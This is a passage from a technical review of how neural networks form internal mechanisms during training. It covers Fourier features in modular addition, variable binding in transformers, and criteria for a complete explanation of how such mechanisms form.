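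If the inputs are 3 and 8, and one unit is $aN/2$, with $N$ neurons for each frequency, the scores are:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 11, the correct sum | 10.5 |
| 6, which is 3 + 3 | 4.75 |
| 16, which is 8 + 8 | 4.75 |
| Each of the other 20 | −1 |

The two false peaks are by-products of the squared cosine. They do little harm, because the softmax exaggerates differences. If the unit equals 1, the correct answer already gets a probability of 99.3%, and larger weights bring it closer to 100%. When the two inputs are the same, both false peaks fall on the correct answer.

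He and colleagues prove this result for neurons that have equal strength, are divided equally among the frequencies, and have phases that cancel as described. They describe the network as taking a majority vote of biased neurons. To see how much variety in frequency and phase matters, they built networks of 128 neurons by hand. With all 11 frequencies, the loss was about $7 \times 10^{-15}$, compared with 0.03 on average for four frequencies and 1.64 for one. Restricting the phases to a fifth of the circle raised the loss to 4.82, which is worse than the 3.14 from guessing uniformly among 23 answers.

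This explanation uses the square, but the trained network used ReLU. He and colleagues replaced ReLU after training, without changing any weights. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, $x^2$, $x^4$, $x^8$ or $e^x$. With $x$ or $x^3$, it fell to about 4%, which is chance level.

The spread of phases explains the difference. Two neurons whose phases differ by 180° have input waves of opposite sign but identical output waves, because the output phase is twice the input phase and doubling 180° gives a full turn. Their contributions cancel under an odd function such as $x^3$, which preserves the difference in sign, and add up under an even function such as $x^2$, which removes it. ReLU is $x/2 + |x|/2$, so its odd part, $x/2$, cancels and only $|x|/2$ contributes. The swap is good evidence that the square is a reasonable stand-in for ReLU in the finished network, though it doesn't show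 that the two activations train in the same way.

### Why each frequency grows separately

To explain formation, He and colleagues analyse gradient flow on all 529 pairs, starting from very small weights. At first the network gives every answer a probability of about $1/23$. The loss therefore pushes up the score of the correct answer for each pair and pushes the other scores down by a small equal amount. If each neuron's weights average zero, the updates for one neuron simplify to

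$$\dot\xi(j) = 2\sum_x \theta(x)\,\theta(j-x), \qquad \dot\theta(j) = 4\sum_x \xi(x+j)\,\theta(x),$$

with all positions taken modulo $p$. The first sum runs over every pair of inputs whose correct answer is $j$, which is how the labels enter the weights. No other neuron's weights appear, so at this stage the neurons develop independently.

If $\theta$ contains a wave of frequency $k$, the first sum produces a wave of the same frequency, because products of waves with different frequencies sum to zero around the whole circle. The second sum works the same way. Each frequency in a neuron therefore affects only itself.

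*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) criticises an earlier analysis for presupposing that the Fourier basis is relevant to modular addition. But any 23 weights can be written as a sum of waves, so writing them that way assumes nothing. The analysis also requires the waves to evolve separately, which here follows from the labels. For a network trained with some random wrong labels, the paper tries to trace the same path from the statistics of the training data to the largest terms in the gradient and then to the choice of frequencies.

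### Growing and turning

Consider one frequency in one neuron, with sizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and phases $\phi$ and $\psi$. Let $D = 2\phi - \psi$ be the phase difference, which is zero when the output phase is exactly double the input phase. Putting the waves into the two update equations gives

$$\dot\alpha = 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \dot\beta = p\,\alpha^2\cos D, \qquad \dot D = -p\left(4\beta + \frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D.$$

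(The main text of the paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket. The plus sign comes from the proof.)

The cosine of $D$ controls how fast the wave grows, and the sine controls how fast its phases turn. At 90° the wave doesn't grow, and its phases turn quickly. Near zero it grows at nearly full speed, and its phases hardly turn. Beyond 90° the cosine is negative, so the wave shrinks until its phases have turned enough to bring $D$ below 90°. If $D$ were exactly 180° it would stay there, but after any small deviation it moves towards zero.

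Combining the equations shows that $\alpha^2\beta\sin D$ and $\alpha^2 - 2\beta^2$ stay constant. Since $\alpha^2\beta$ is the neuron's strength, $\sin D$ must shrink as the neuron gets stronger, which brings the phases into line. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ start out equal and $D$ starts at 60°. When $\beta$ has doubled, the neuron is 14 times as strong, so $\sin D$ has shrunk by the same factor and $D$ is about 3.5°. The phases can therefore align while the weights are still tiny and the network's predictions close to uniform.

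He and colleagues prove three results about this early period. All three use the square as the activation function, but they differ in how they treat the starting weights and the small approximation errors.

| Result | Starting weights of each neuron | Approximation errors |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron keeps its single frequency | One frequency, same small size everywhere | Bounded |
| Its phases align | One frequency, same small size everywhere | Ignored |
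| The best-aligned frequency comes to dominate | All frequencies, same small size everywhere | Ignored |

The first theorem covers training until the weights have grown by a constant factor. Up to then, frequencies that started at zero stay negligible compared with the starting size $\kappa$. This requires $\kappa$ to be much smaller than $M^{-1/3}$, which is 0.125 for $M = 512$ neurons. In the experiment that checks this, He and colleagues used 0.02, and the frequencies that started at zero stayed close to zero.

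The second theorem states that alignment time is proportional to $1/(p\kappa)$, and that neurons starting more than 90° from alignment take longer. It also helps explain why the final phases vary so much. How far a neuron's phases turn depends on its initial phase difference, which is independent of its initial input phase. Input phases that start evenly spread therefore end evenly spread, and each output phase ends at twice its input phase. The theorem proves this in the limit of infinitely many neurons. The finished network needs this spread of phases to cancel its errors.

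### How one frequency wins

An ordinary random start contains every frequency, so the first two theorems don't explain why each neuron ends with only one. In word embeddings, the text gives each direction its own growth rate, but in modular addition every frequency follows the same equations with the same constants. The frequency a neuron ends with must therefore depend on its random starting weights rather than on the data.

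Small initial differences matter because growth speeds up as a wave gets larger. Once a wave has aligned, $\alpha^2$ approaches $2\beta^2$, and the equation for $\beta$ becomes

$$\dot\beta = 2p\beta^2.$$

Suppose two such waves start with $\beta$ at 1.1 and 1.0 in some small unit. When the first reaches 100, the second has only reached 9.9. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the first would still be only 10% ahead. Singh and colleagues' three-part toy model of induction heads has the same kind of growth. There are three factors here too, because the input weights enter twice through the square and the output weights enter once. If the equation always held, $\beta$ would become infinite in a finite time, so it must stop applying before then, once the weights are large enough to change the predictions.

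The third result, a corollary, covers a neuron whose frequencies all start at the same size. If one wave is at least as large and as well aligned as another, it stays that way. The frequency with the smallest phase difference, measured in either direction around the circle, therefore comes to dominate the others. This happens within a time of order $\log p/(p\kappa)$, with a probability that approaches one as $p$ grows.

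He and colleagues call this the lottery ticket mechanism and describe the winner as the frequency with the largest starting size and the smallest phase difference. The proof covers only the phase difference. The evidence that size also matters comes from their simulations, in which waves that started larger and better aligned had grown more after 10,000 steps. The corollary does not determine which frequency wins when one starts larger but another starts better aligned.

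Because no frequency has an advantage on average, a wide network should include all of them. With 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, each frequency should win in about 47 neurons, and the chance that any is missing is practically zero. A network of 20 neurons would lack any given frequency about 15% of the time.

### Memorising first, then removing the extra frequencies

None of this involves grokking, which requires held-out data. He and colleagues trained the ReLU network on a random 75% of the pairs, holding out the rest, with a weight decay of 2.0. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a wave fades unless the loss gradient keeps restoring it. They used the inverse participation ratio to measure how concentrated each neuron's weights were in a few Fourier coefficients. This ratio is the sum of the coefficients' fourth powers divided by the square of the sum of their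 squares. It is 1 if only one coefficient is non-zero and $1/n$ if $n$ of them are equally large and the rest are zero.

| Stage | Size of the weights | Frequencies in each neuron | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation, to about step 2,200 | Grows quickly | One starts to dominate, others remain | Rises to about 70% |
| First generalisation stage, to about step 10,000 | Grows more slowly | The weaker ones fade | Approaches 100% |
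| Second generalisation stage | Shrinks | Close to a single one | Slowly reaches 100% |

The 70% accuracy on held-out pairs after memorisation is misleading. The network adds the two input weights, so it gives the same output for (3, 8) and (8, 3), and about three quarters of the held-out pairs appear in the training set in reverse order. The network failed completely on pairs that did not appear in training in either order.

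Memorisation also happened in two steps. By about step 1,000, the network had learned the sums that it saw in both orders, because the training set included both a pair and its mirror image. Its accuracy on the remaining training pairs had fallen to zero. It then learned those pairs along with their held-out mirror images.

The equations for early training suggest why the memorising network is not a clean set of waves. When training includes every input pair, the sums run all the way around the circle, so the products of different frequencies cancel and the frequencies stay separate. With a quarter of the pairs missing, the cancellation is no longer exact, and each wave disturbs the others. He et al. describe the result as a perturbed Fourier solution and attribute the later improvement to weight decay removing the weaker frequencies.

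This explanation of grokking is plausible, but it rests on observation. He and colleagues infer from the curves that the loss and weight decay both drive training while the weights grow, and that weight decay takes over once the weights shrink. Switching off weight decay after memorisation would test this more directly. Their theorems cover neither weight decay nor training on part of the data.

### Between early training and the finished network

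The proofs don't cover the stage of training between early growth and the finished network. The theorems on growth apply while the weights are tiny and the predictions almost uniform, whereas the finished network gives nearly all the probability to one answer. Only the experiments show that the winning frequencies and aligned phases last through the period in between.

The two sets of assumptions are also hard to satisfy together. Calculating the scores requires neurons of similar strength, but training with the square activation often leaves a few neurons much stronger than the rest, because neurons that start well aligned grow first and the others stay weaker. He and colleagues say that normalising the gradient can reduce this imbalance. ReLU produced neurons of similar strength without normalisation, but the theory for ReLU covers much less.

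For ReLU, the analysis covers only the gradient at weights that already consist of a single frequency. In the limit of large $p$, the gradient also pushes the weights towards multiples of that frequency, but the push towards the $r$-th multiple is weaker by a factor of about $r^2$. If the phases are already aligned, the gradient's component at the original frequency increases the wave's amplitude without shifting its phase. Consistent with this analysis, a neuron that started at frequency 1 in an experiment developed small components at frequencies 3 and 5 in its input weights. These results make it likely that ReLU networks form waves for similar reasons, but the analysis doesn't follow the neuron through training or cover the competition between frequencies.

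The theory also assumes that $p$ is an odd prime. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes the extra structure that other moduli have. Modulo 6, for example, the numbers divide into {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}, and a wave with two cycles has the same value at both numbers in each set. The paper calls these sets cosets and describes neurons as performing similar computations in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers.

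### Other accounts of the same features

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) study the end point of training. According to He and colleagues, Morwani and colleagues characterise the networks with the largest margin under an unusual penalty on the size of the weights. The margin is the correct answer's score minus the average score. This explains why waves are a good solution but not how training reaches them. The result is compatible with He and colleagues' own account, because they show that when the weights are small, lowering the ordinary loss is approximately the same as raising the average margin.

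Tian analysed training itself in 2024, using a modified squared loss. He and colleagues summarise Tian's argument using a sum over all neurons, in which each neuron contributes the product of three Fourier coefficients, two from its input weights and one from its output weights. In a heuristic calculation for infinitely many neurons, this sum goes to one if the three frequencies match and to zero if they don't. Neurons that each have a single frequency and aligned phases would produce this result, but the sum can also be zero because the contributions of different neurons cancel, so the result does not establish what happens inside any one neuron, which is what the equations for $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $D$ describe. Wang and Wang made Tian's argument rigorous in 2025 by treating the neurons as a continuous distribution.

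Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, follow training for longer. They start from small weights and approximate training as two repeating steps. First, dormant neurons align with a useful direction while the loss stays flat. Then one of them grows quickly, the loss drops, and the active neurons adjust together. They prove that this approximation becomes exact for diagonal linear networks, a simpler kind, as the starting weights approach zero. For modular addition with a squared activation, the approximation predicts that the network learns Fourier features in decreasing order of coefficient size.

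Kunin and colleagues call this the first complete characterisation of training on the task, but He and colleagues, writing later, treat the behaviour of individual neurons as an open problem. The two analyses mostly cover different things. He and colleagues study the frequencies inside a neuron that Kunin and colleagues would call dormant, while Kunin and colleagues study the order in which the whole network acquires features. With the square, He and colleagues saw a few neurons grow long before the others, as one would expect if neurons become active one at a time.

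There is less theory for networks with attention. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) explains training in a simplified transformer through the two processes in its title. A simulation that treats the embeddings as moving particles supports the explanation, but the paper gives only a qualitative argument for why the processes occur.

*A Mechanistic Study of Transformers Training Dynamics* uses sparse modular addition, in which only some of the tokens in a sequence count towards the sum. The network therefore needs attention to find the relevant tokens before adding them, which is unnecessary in the two-number task. Gradient descent built specialised attention circuits, called clustering heads, that solve the problem. The researchers observed these circuits forming but did not prove that they must form. Learning took place in two stages, with occasional spikes in the loss that the researchers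 trace to the sharp curvature of the normalisation layers. The network that He and colleagues studied has no normalisation layers, so its equations leave out this source of instability as well as attention.

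## Variable binding: learning to store a value and look it up

A network that adds 15 and 12 modulo 23 receives both numbers directly. Programs often give a name instead, and the reader has to look up its value:

```
b = 8
k = 3
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The last line is a query for the value of z. To find that it is 8, one follows z to q, q to b and b to 8, ignoring k. Variable binding means associating a name with a value so that a later step can use the name to look up the value. A conventional computer does this with memory addresses, but a transformer has no such memory built in. It also can't store "b = 8" in its weights, because the next program may set b to 5. Cognitive scientists have long disagreed about whether neural networks could learn to bind variables.

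### Following a chain of names

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 programs. Each program had 16 assignments, with letters as names and digits as values, followed by a query. The answer was one to four assignments away, and other chains of names were distractors.

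| Training steps | Accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Outputs digits, with no system for choosing one |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | Jumps to 56% | Often outputs the digit on line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Rises to over 99.9% | Follows the chain |

The shortcuts worked because of how Wu and colleagues generated the programs. Line 1 always contains a digit, since no earlier variable exists. When a later line referred to a variable, the chance of extending a given chain was proportional to the cube of its length. Chains that started early therefore tended to become the longest, and the query favoured long chains too. Midway through training, the network was right over 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1, and about 65% of the time when it was on line 2. Wu and colleagues sampled programs this way because, on simpler programs, networks could succeed through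 other shortcuts, such as picking the value of the longest chain.

Runs with six random seeds all went through the same phases. A network trained without 10% of the name-number pairings learned just as well, so it had not simply memorised the pairings.

### Where the network keeps names and numbers

To trace a value, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of the chain. They then copied activations from the altered run into the original run, one location at a time, and checked whether the network output the new digit.

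In most programs, the value moved along the chain of assignments. For b = 8, q = b and z = q, it moved from the token "8" to the "b" in "q = b", then to the "q" in "z = q", and finally to the query. A head in layer 6 carried out most of the first move. Heads in layers 7 to 9 carried out the next two, with one head in layer 8 contributing to both.

A position that needs the value of b has to find the right 8, so the token "8" must also carry the name b. Wu and colleagues trained two sparse linear classifiers on the residual stream, one to predict the digit and one to predict the name. The digit classifier used 10 principal components and the name classifier used 26. Swapping only the digit components between programs had the predicted effect in 92.17% of cases, and swapping only the name components did so in 87.08%. The network therefore uses one subspace for the name, which serves as an address,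 and another for the digit stored there.

The model does not seem to keep a table of every variable. Linear probes on the line-break tokens recovered the complete table less than 9% of the time, though the model could spread a table over other positions.

The tracing is incomplete for long chains, as Wu and colleagues lost track of the value after the second assignment in four-step programs. Yet the network handled chains of up to 13 steps when the answer was not on the first two lines. A value that moved one step per layer could not get through 13 steps in 12 layers. The network may be merging steps, for example by determining at "z = q" that q refers to b and then fetching the value directly from b. Changing the digit would not reveal this, because the reference to b is the same in both versions. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024)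 proves for a simplified model of attention that the minimum number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length, which is consistent with such merging.

### What became of the shortcuts

The network stopped relying on the line-2 shortcut as the general mechanism developed, but it kept the line-1 shortcut. When the answer was on line 1, the digit still went almost directly to the final token, and replacing the digit at that token changed the answer in over 80% of cases throughout training.

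This left a weakness that did not show up on the test set. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply in programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines, but when the answer was on a later line, accuracy stayed high in programs of 2 to 25 lines.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the network built its general mechanism on top of the shortcuts. Their interventions show that the mechanism coexists with the line-1 shortcut and overrides it when necessary. The mechanism may still have formed independently, since it uses different layers and positions from the shortcut. Retraining on programs whose first line gives no clue to the answer would show whether the shortcut helped the mechanism form.

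Training data can determine whether a network learns a shortcut or something more abstract. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB with arbitrary tokens. When each network first reached 95% accuracy, they tested for an abstract variable by replacing the average activation for role A with the one for role B and counting how often the answer changed to match.

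| Tokens in the vocabulary | Rules | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | Close to 100% |

Networks with small vocabularies first solved the task without the abstract variable, and developed the variable only after much more training. Li and Webb found some of the same effects of data in a task that binds entities to attributes. They also found signs of both mechanisms in networks without attention, so a derivation that relies on attention can't cover every way of learning to bind.

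### Adding a number that has to be fetched

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, combined variable binding with addition modulo 59. Their transformer has two layers with one attention head each, and an MLP only in the second layer. It reads sequences of 16 tokens with up to 12 different names. Without the filler tokens, one of them is

```
c 1   f 17   a 42   + f 19 =
```

The names c, f and a have the values 1, 17 and 42, and the network has to add f and 19. It does so in four steps:

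1. In layer 1, each assigned number attends to the name before it. The position of 17 now contains 17 and a copy of f.
2. Also in layer 1, the "=" token attends to the two operands and copies f and 19.
3. In layer 2, the copy of f at "=" matches the copy of f at 17, so "=" attends to 17. It also attends to 19.
4. The head adds the value vectors of 17 and 19, and the MLP turns the result into 36.

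The first three steps resemble an induction circuit, except that the fetched token goes into a calculation instead of straight to the output.

Exoo and colleagues checked that the network uses the same adder for names and plain numbers. The input to the MLP was nearly identical for sequences with the same underlying sum, with or without names. When the researchers bypassed attention and gave the MLP the value vectors directly, it was right on 99.94% of all pairs. Its neurons contained the waves found in other networks that learn modular addition. The full network scored 99.4% on sums that did not appear in training in any form.

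The network learned plain sums within about 5,000 steps. Accuracy on sums with names then jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400, as name matching in layer 2 became sharp. A smaller improvement between steps 14,500 and 16,000 corrected the errors on sums with b as the second operand. The researchers say they left this combination out of training, though elsewhere they say they excluded b from the first position. A second run showed similar jumps at different times.

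### How one update creates the match

*Assign and Add* also contains a theorem about the match in layer 2. The theorem assumes that the adder and layer 1 already work, and that training updates only layer 2's merged query-key matrix $W$, on sums with one variable.

Suppose a sequence has a single assignment, "f 17", and the sum f + 19. Let $n = 17$ be the assigned number and $m = 19$ the other operand. Let $e_n$ be the vector for the number, $c_f$ the copy of the name f, and $p_=$ the vector for the position of "=". All such vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. The position of 17 contains $e_n + c_f$ plus a vector for its place in the sequence, and "=" contains $c_f + p_=$. The attention score from "=", with residual stream $x_=$, to a position with residual stream $x_t$ is $x_t^\top W x_=$.

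1. Set the starting attention. The initial matrix gives every number a score of $\beta$ and adds another $\beta$ for the operand positions. The operand 19 therefore starts with $2\beta$ and the assigned 17 with $\beta$. If $\beta = \ln 16$ in a sequence of 16 tokens, 19 gets 85% of the attention and 17 gets 5%.

2. Calculate the adder's output. With attention weights $a_m$ on 19 and $a_n$ on 17, the MLP in the theorem gives a score of

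   $$a_m^2 \text{ to } 2m, \qquad a_n^2 \text{ to } 2n, \qquad 2a_ma_n \text{ to } m+n.$$

   Here 38 gets 0.72, 34 gets 0.003, and the correct answer, 36, gets 0.09. The network is mostly adding 19 to itself.

3. Average over the data. The theorem scales the outputs down so far that all $N = 59$ answers are about equally likely. The loss then pushes the correct answer's score up and pushes every score down by $1/N$ as much. The answer $2m$ is correct only if $n = m$, which happens in one sequence out of $N$, so the pushes on it cancel. They also cancel for $2n$. Only the term $2a_ma_n$ is left.

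4. Differentiate that term with respect to the attention scores:

   $$\frac{\partial (a_ma_n)}{\partial s_n} = a_ma_n(1-2a_n), \qquad \frac{\partial (a_ma_n)}{\partial s_m} = a_ma_n(1-2a_m).$$

The product is largest when 17 and 19 each get half the attention, so the score for 17, which has less than half, rises, and the score for 19, which has more, falls.

5. Turn the change in scores into a change in weights. Raising the score from "=" to 17 adds a multiple of $x_{17}x_=^\top$ to $W$. The place of the assignment and the assigned number vary from sequence to sequence, so their contributions spread over many directions. There are only $V = 12$ names, so each name's contribution is larger. If $V$ is much smaller than both $N$ and the sequence length $T$, and the step size is chosen suitably, the update is approximately

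   $$\Delta W \approx \sum_v c_v\,(c_v + p_=)^\top - (\text{terms that lower attention to } m).$$

6. Apply the new matrix to a longer sequence. When "=" contains f, the position holding a copy of f gains a score of 2, while positions holding other names gain 1. Attention now favours 17 over 1 and 42.

These updates reinforce each other because the adder already exists. For every name and every pair of numbers, the correct answer's score rises when "=" attends to both operands. With an untrained MLP, fetching 17 would change the output in no particular direction, and the updates would largely cancel.

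### What the theorem takes as given

Exoo et al. build the adder from a known formula and keep it fixed. He et al. have analysed how such waves start to grow, but in a network without attention, so the two results do not combine into one explanation.

The theorem's assumption that the first layer has already copied f to "=" is harder to reconcile with the experiment. In the real network just before the jump, "=" attended only to the plain number when the sum contained one variable. Without the copy of f, the update in step 5 would reduce to $\sum_v c_v p_=^\top$, which raises attention to every assigned number equally, regardless of which variable is in the sum. The first-layer link and the second-layer match formed during the same 100 steps, and the theorem explains only how the match could follow from the link.

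The researchers also chose the starting matrix by hand to imitate the attention they had seen before the jump, rather than deriving it from training on plain sums. They assumed small outputs for convenience too, although a network that has mastered plain sums gives confident answers, not nearly uniform ones. $V$ also has to be much smaller than $T$, but the experiment had 12 names and 16 tokens.

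Even under these assumptions, one update may not produce a working network. In the example, the step size in the theorem would lower the score of 19 from 5.5 to −3.6. Nearly all the attention would then go to 17, and the network would add 17 to itself. Smaller steps would avoid this, because updates start to raise the score of 19 once it has less than half the attention. The theorem is best read as deriving the direction in which the match starts to grow.

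### When one mechanism depends on another

A mechanism that forms from scratch starts from random weights, which a few averages can often describe, but the match in *Assign and Add* forms in a network that is already partly trained. A full account of the match has to derive that network too, which means explaining why the adder forms first and why training then reuses it instead of building another.

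Plain sums train the adder directly, whereas the match gets a consistent signal only through the adder, which would explain why the adder forms first. A plausible reason the network reuses the adder is that once "=" attends to 17, the MLP receives the same vectors as in a plain sum and already gives the right answer, so a second adder would hardly reduce the loss. Exoo and colleagues found that the network needed at least about one two-variable sum for every five plain sums, but they did not test whether it could learn to fetch values without any plain sums.

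Muşat tested what happens without easier examples by training 64 transformers to follow chains of three links and output only the last item. All of them failed. When another 64 had to output every item along chains of five links, the loss fell for the nearest item first, then the next, in every run. In a 24-layer network, an induction head formed first, and later heads used its output to reach further along the chain. Wu and colleagues' network needed no intermediate answers, perhaps because a quarter of its programs were only one step long.

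Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) derive such an order in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*. Their task alternates $k$ lookups in the input with $k$ fixed mappings that the network must store in its weights. A similar problem is working out when John plays from a text that says he plays quarterback and the football game is on Sunday, which requires already knowing that quarterbacks play football. They prove that algorithms which learn only from averages over the data, a common model of gradient descent, need a number of samples or queries that grows exponentially with $k$ if they see only the full task. If the data also includes shorter versions with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $k$ lookups, gradient descent needs only polynomially many samples.

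The shorter versions can all be present from the start. A layer whose query-key weights are zero attends evenly to every position, so its output contains no information about the answer, and the layers after it get zero gradient. Each layer can therefore learn only after the one before it. This argument derives the order of learning, though Wang and colleagues fix the value matrices by hand in the pattern the solution needs. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) reports a similar effect in experiments, where networks sometimes needed broad training data to learn a narrow skill that depended on other skills.

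Transformers do not always learn skills in the order a person would expect. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that transformers learning arithmetic often learn the higher digits of an answer before the lower ones, although carries pass from lower digits to higher ones. In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) trained a small transformer on variable assignment and introduced addition only at step 1,500. The model learned both, even though this order was the reverse of the one in *Assign and Add*.

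Zhao and Du attribute the late learning of binding to competition between tokens for attention. Early in training, attention concentrates on common tokens such as "=" and ";", so the right variable gets almost no attention and therefore almost no gradient. In *Assign and Add*, the signal for fetching 17 is likewise proportional to $a_n$. When Zhao and Du blocked the gradients from the common tokens, the network learned binding sooner. This supports their explanation, although their theory treats the loss as quadratic and assumes that it curves more steeply for syntax.

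A mechanism can depend on one that later replaces it. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2025) found that in-context learning shares some subcircuits with the strategy that eventually replaces it. In the networks studied, in-context learning could form quickly only because its replacement was already slowly developing.

Such dependencies are harder to trace in language models, which can use several binding mechanisms at once. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that they retrieve bound entities partly by position, which becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list, and partly by two other mechanisms with sharper signals. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) proposes that tasks emerge in a similar order across models during pretraining, each no later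 than the tasks that build on it. Even if that holds, two abilities could appear in the expected order without sharing any parts. To establish that a later ability reuses an earlier mechanism, researchers would have to find that mechanism in a checkpoint, then show that the later ability fails when they disable it.

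## What a complete explanation of formation would contain

Wu and colleagues can change a transformer's answer by swapping a digit it has stored, but they have not derived how training built that storage. Karkada and colleagues derived the geometry of word embeddings, including the circle formed by the months, but did not test whether a language model uses that circle. Researchers have no agreed standard for a complete explanation of formation. Such an explanation would need at least seven things, because leaving out any one of them allows a particular kind of mistake.

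### Seven requirements

1. A variable with a tested causal role. Researchers have to change the variable inside the network and see the output change as expected. Otherwise they may end up explaining something the network never uses. Biderman and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which single neurons in BERT seemed to encode simple concepts, partly because the datasets that the researchers inspected were so narrow.

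2. A data relation stated independently of the network. It is circular to say that induction heads form because the data rewards induction. Repeated pairs of tokens are a better candidate, since one can count them in the text, or take them out of the loss, before any network exists.

3. Updates derived from the loss, the architecture and the optimizer. Without this step, all we know is that the data contains a relation and that the network contains a matching variable. The same data might also have produced a different variable, or none.

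4. An account of the whole run, including the starting weights and competing solutions. A theorem about early training may describe a component that later fades, as class-selective neurons partly do in image classifiers. The starting weights matter because they can decide which solution wins, as they do in modular addition.

5. A demonstration that the mechanism produces the behaviour. A variable can have some effect on the output while most of the behaviour comes from elsewhere. Induction heads account for much of a model's copying, but Şahin and colleagues found that a model with hardly any of them could still work out rules from examples.

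6. Stability across seeds and scales. A single run may be an accident. Biderman and colleagues report that when an ability is only just emerging, models with different random seeds fall into clusters that generalise differently and have different internal mechanisms. An explanation based on one run might fit only one of the clusters.

7. A prediction that could have failed. Researchers who have already seen the finished network can adjust their assumptions until the derivation produces it. Biderman and colleagues give Charles Darwin as a model of better practice. In 1862 he examined an orchid with a nectar spur almost 30 cm long and predicted that Madagascar must have a moth that could reach the bottom. Others found the moth more than four decades later.

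### The seven cases compared

| Case | Causal role | Data relation | Updates derived | Whole run | Produces behaviour | Seeds and scales | Prediction at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, observed and clamped | Yes, in small models | Partly | No | Partly | Yes, in small models | Many sizes, one seed each | Yes |
| Attention heads under altered training | Yes | For copying, not syntax | Estimated | No | For copying | A few sizes, few seeds | Yes |
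| Months, years and maps | Untested | Yes | Yes, for a simplified loss | Mostly | Partly | Similar shapes in two larger models | Yes |
| Causal graphs | Yes, by construction | Yes | Yes, for a reduced network | In two imposed stages | Yes, with a weak bound | Small networks only | Yes |
| Beliefs | Yes | Yes | General formulas only | No | Yes | Many small networks | Yes, but it failed elsewhere |
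| Modular addition | Yes | Yes | For early training | Beginning and end | Yes, for an idealised network | Small networks only | Partly |
| Variable binding | Yes | Yes | One update | No | Mostly | Six seeds, one size | No |

Each row of the table takes the best evidence from any network in that case, so it can make the evidence look more complete than it is for any single network. For beliefs, the causal test comes from Mohammadpour and Franke's tiny transformers, while the formulas come from Agarwal and colleagues' general analysis of attention. The failed prediction was that beliefs require content-based routing, which did not hold for the recurrent networks that Shai and colleagues tested. The prediction was still useful because it was specific enough for an experiment to disprove.

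Researchers have derived the updates only for simplified networks, which merge the query and key matrices, replace ReLU with a square or train one layer at a time. For BERT, the Pythia models and Olsson's 13-billion-parameter transformer, the evidence comes from removing components, retraining or comparing checkpoints. This is mostly because deriving an update requires averaging the gradient over all the data, which is manageable only if a few quantities determine the result. Removing a head or retraining on different text requires only enough computing power, and researchers can do it without knowing the steps in between.

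The derivation for word embeddings comes closest to combining the two, because Karkada and colleagues checked their simplifications one at a time against ordinary word2vec. The other derivations come with experiments on less simplified networks, but these rarely isolate the effect of a single assumption. Measuring what a simplification changes makes the simplified network much better evidence about a real one.

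### Predicting, intervening and designing

Biderman and colleagues propose judging progress by what researchers can do, in three steps of increasing difficulty. The first is to predict a property of a model from its training setup, ideally before the run begins. The second is to recognise that a run is going wrong and redirect it. The third is to choose properties and design a training procedure that reliably produces them.

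Researchers can already use scaling laws to predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of computation used to train it, and companies plan training runs around these predictions. Other properties are harder to predict. Researchers working on the Pythia models predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text it saw later in training. Their first experiments suggested that the order made no difference, but later work with better methods supported the prediction. Still, nobody can reliably tell which passages a large model will memorise before training it.

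Designing training to produce a chosen result is harder still. Suppose we want an image generator to show women in each profession in proportion to their real share of its workers. Training on images with the same proportions does not achieve this, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does.

Among the seven cases, the growth times for word embeddings are a prediction from the text alone, and suppressing syntactic attention in BERT is an intervention. Wang and Murfet's experiment with brackets is close to design, but it worked for a different reason than they had predicted.

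That result illustrates a caveat in the proposal by Biderman and colleagues, who treat the three abilities as necessary but not sufficient signs of understanding. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to old runs, or find a good procedure by trying enough of them, without knowing why it works. The requirements above therefore include a derivation as well as a successful prediction.

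### What theory and interpretability supply each other

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic that derivations will reach realistic networks. They call the expected theory "learning mechanics" because it would describe how weights move under gradients, much as physics describes how objects move under forces. Three of the 14 authors (Simon, Kunin and Karkada) also worked on the theories of word embeddings or modular addition, so they are arguing for their own line of research.

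They want this theory to start from first principles, make quantitative predictions, and cover the training process, the internal representations and the final weights together. It should also be simple and useful, with clearly stated limits. They expect it mainly to describe coarse averages, as statistical mechanics describes a gas without following every particle. A theory could describe those averages well and still not explain an induction head, which is a much finer detail than the loss.

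Interpretability could help fill that gap. Simon and colleagues compare it to biology and their theory to physics. Interpretability researchers often assume that features correspond to directions in activation space, that mechanisms occupy only part of a network, that few features matter for any one input, and that complex computations consist of simpler ones. Theory could show when training makes these assumptions true, as the verb agreement example does for a single direction in a very small network.

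In return, interpretability has given theorists specific things to explain, such as induction heads and the waves in modular addition. Simon and colleagues add that it has drawn attention to the structure of data, which older theory tended to replace with something much simpler.

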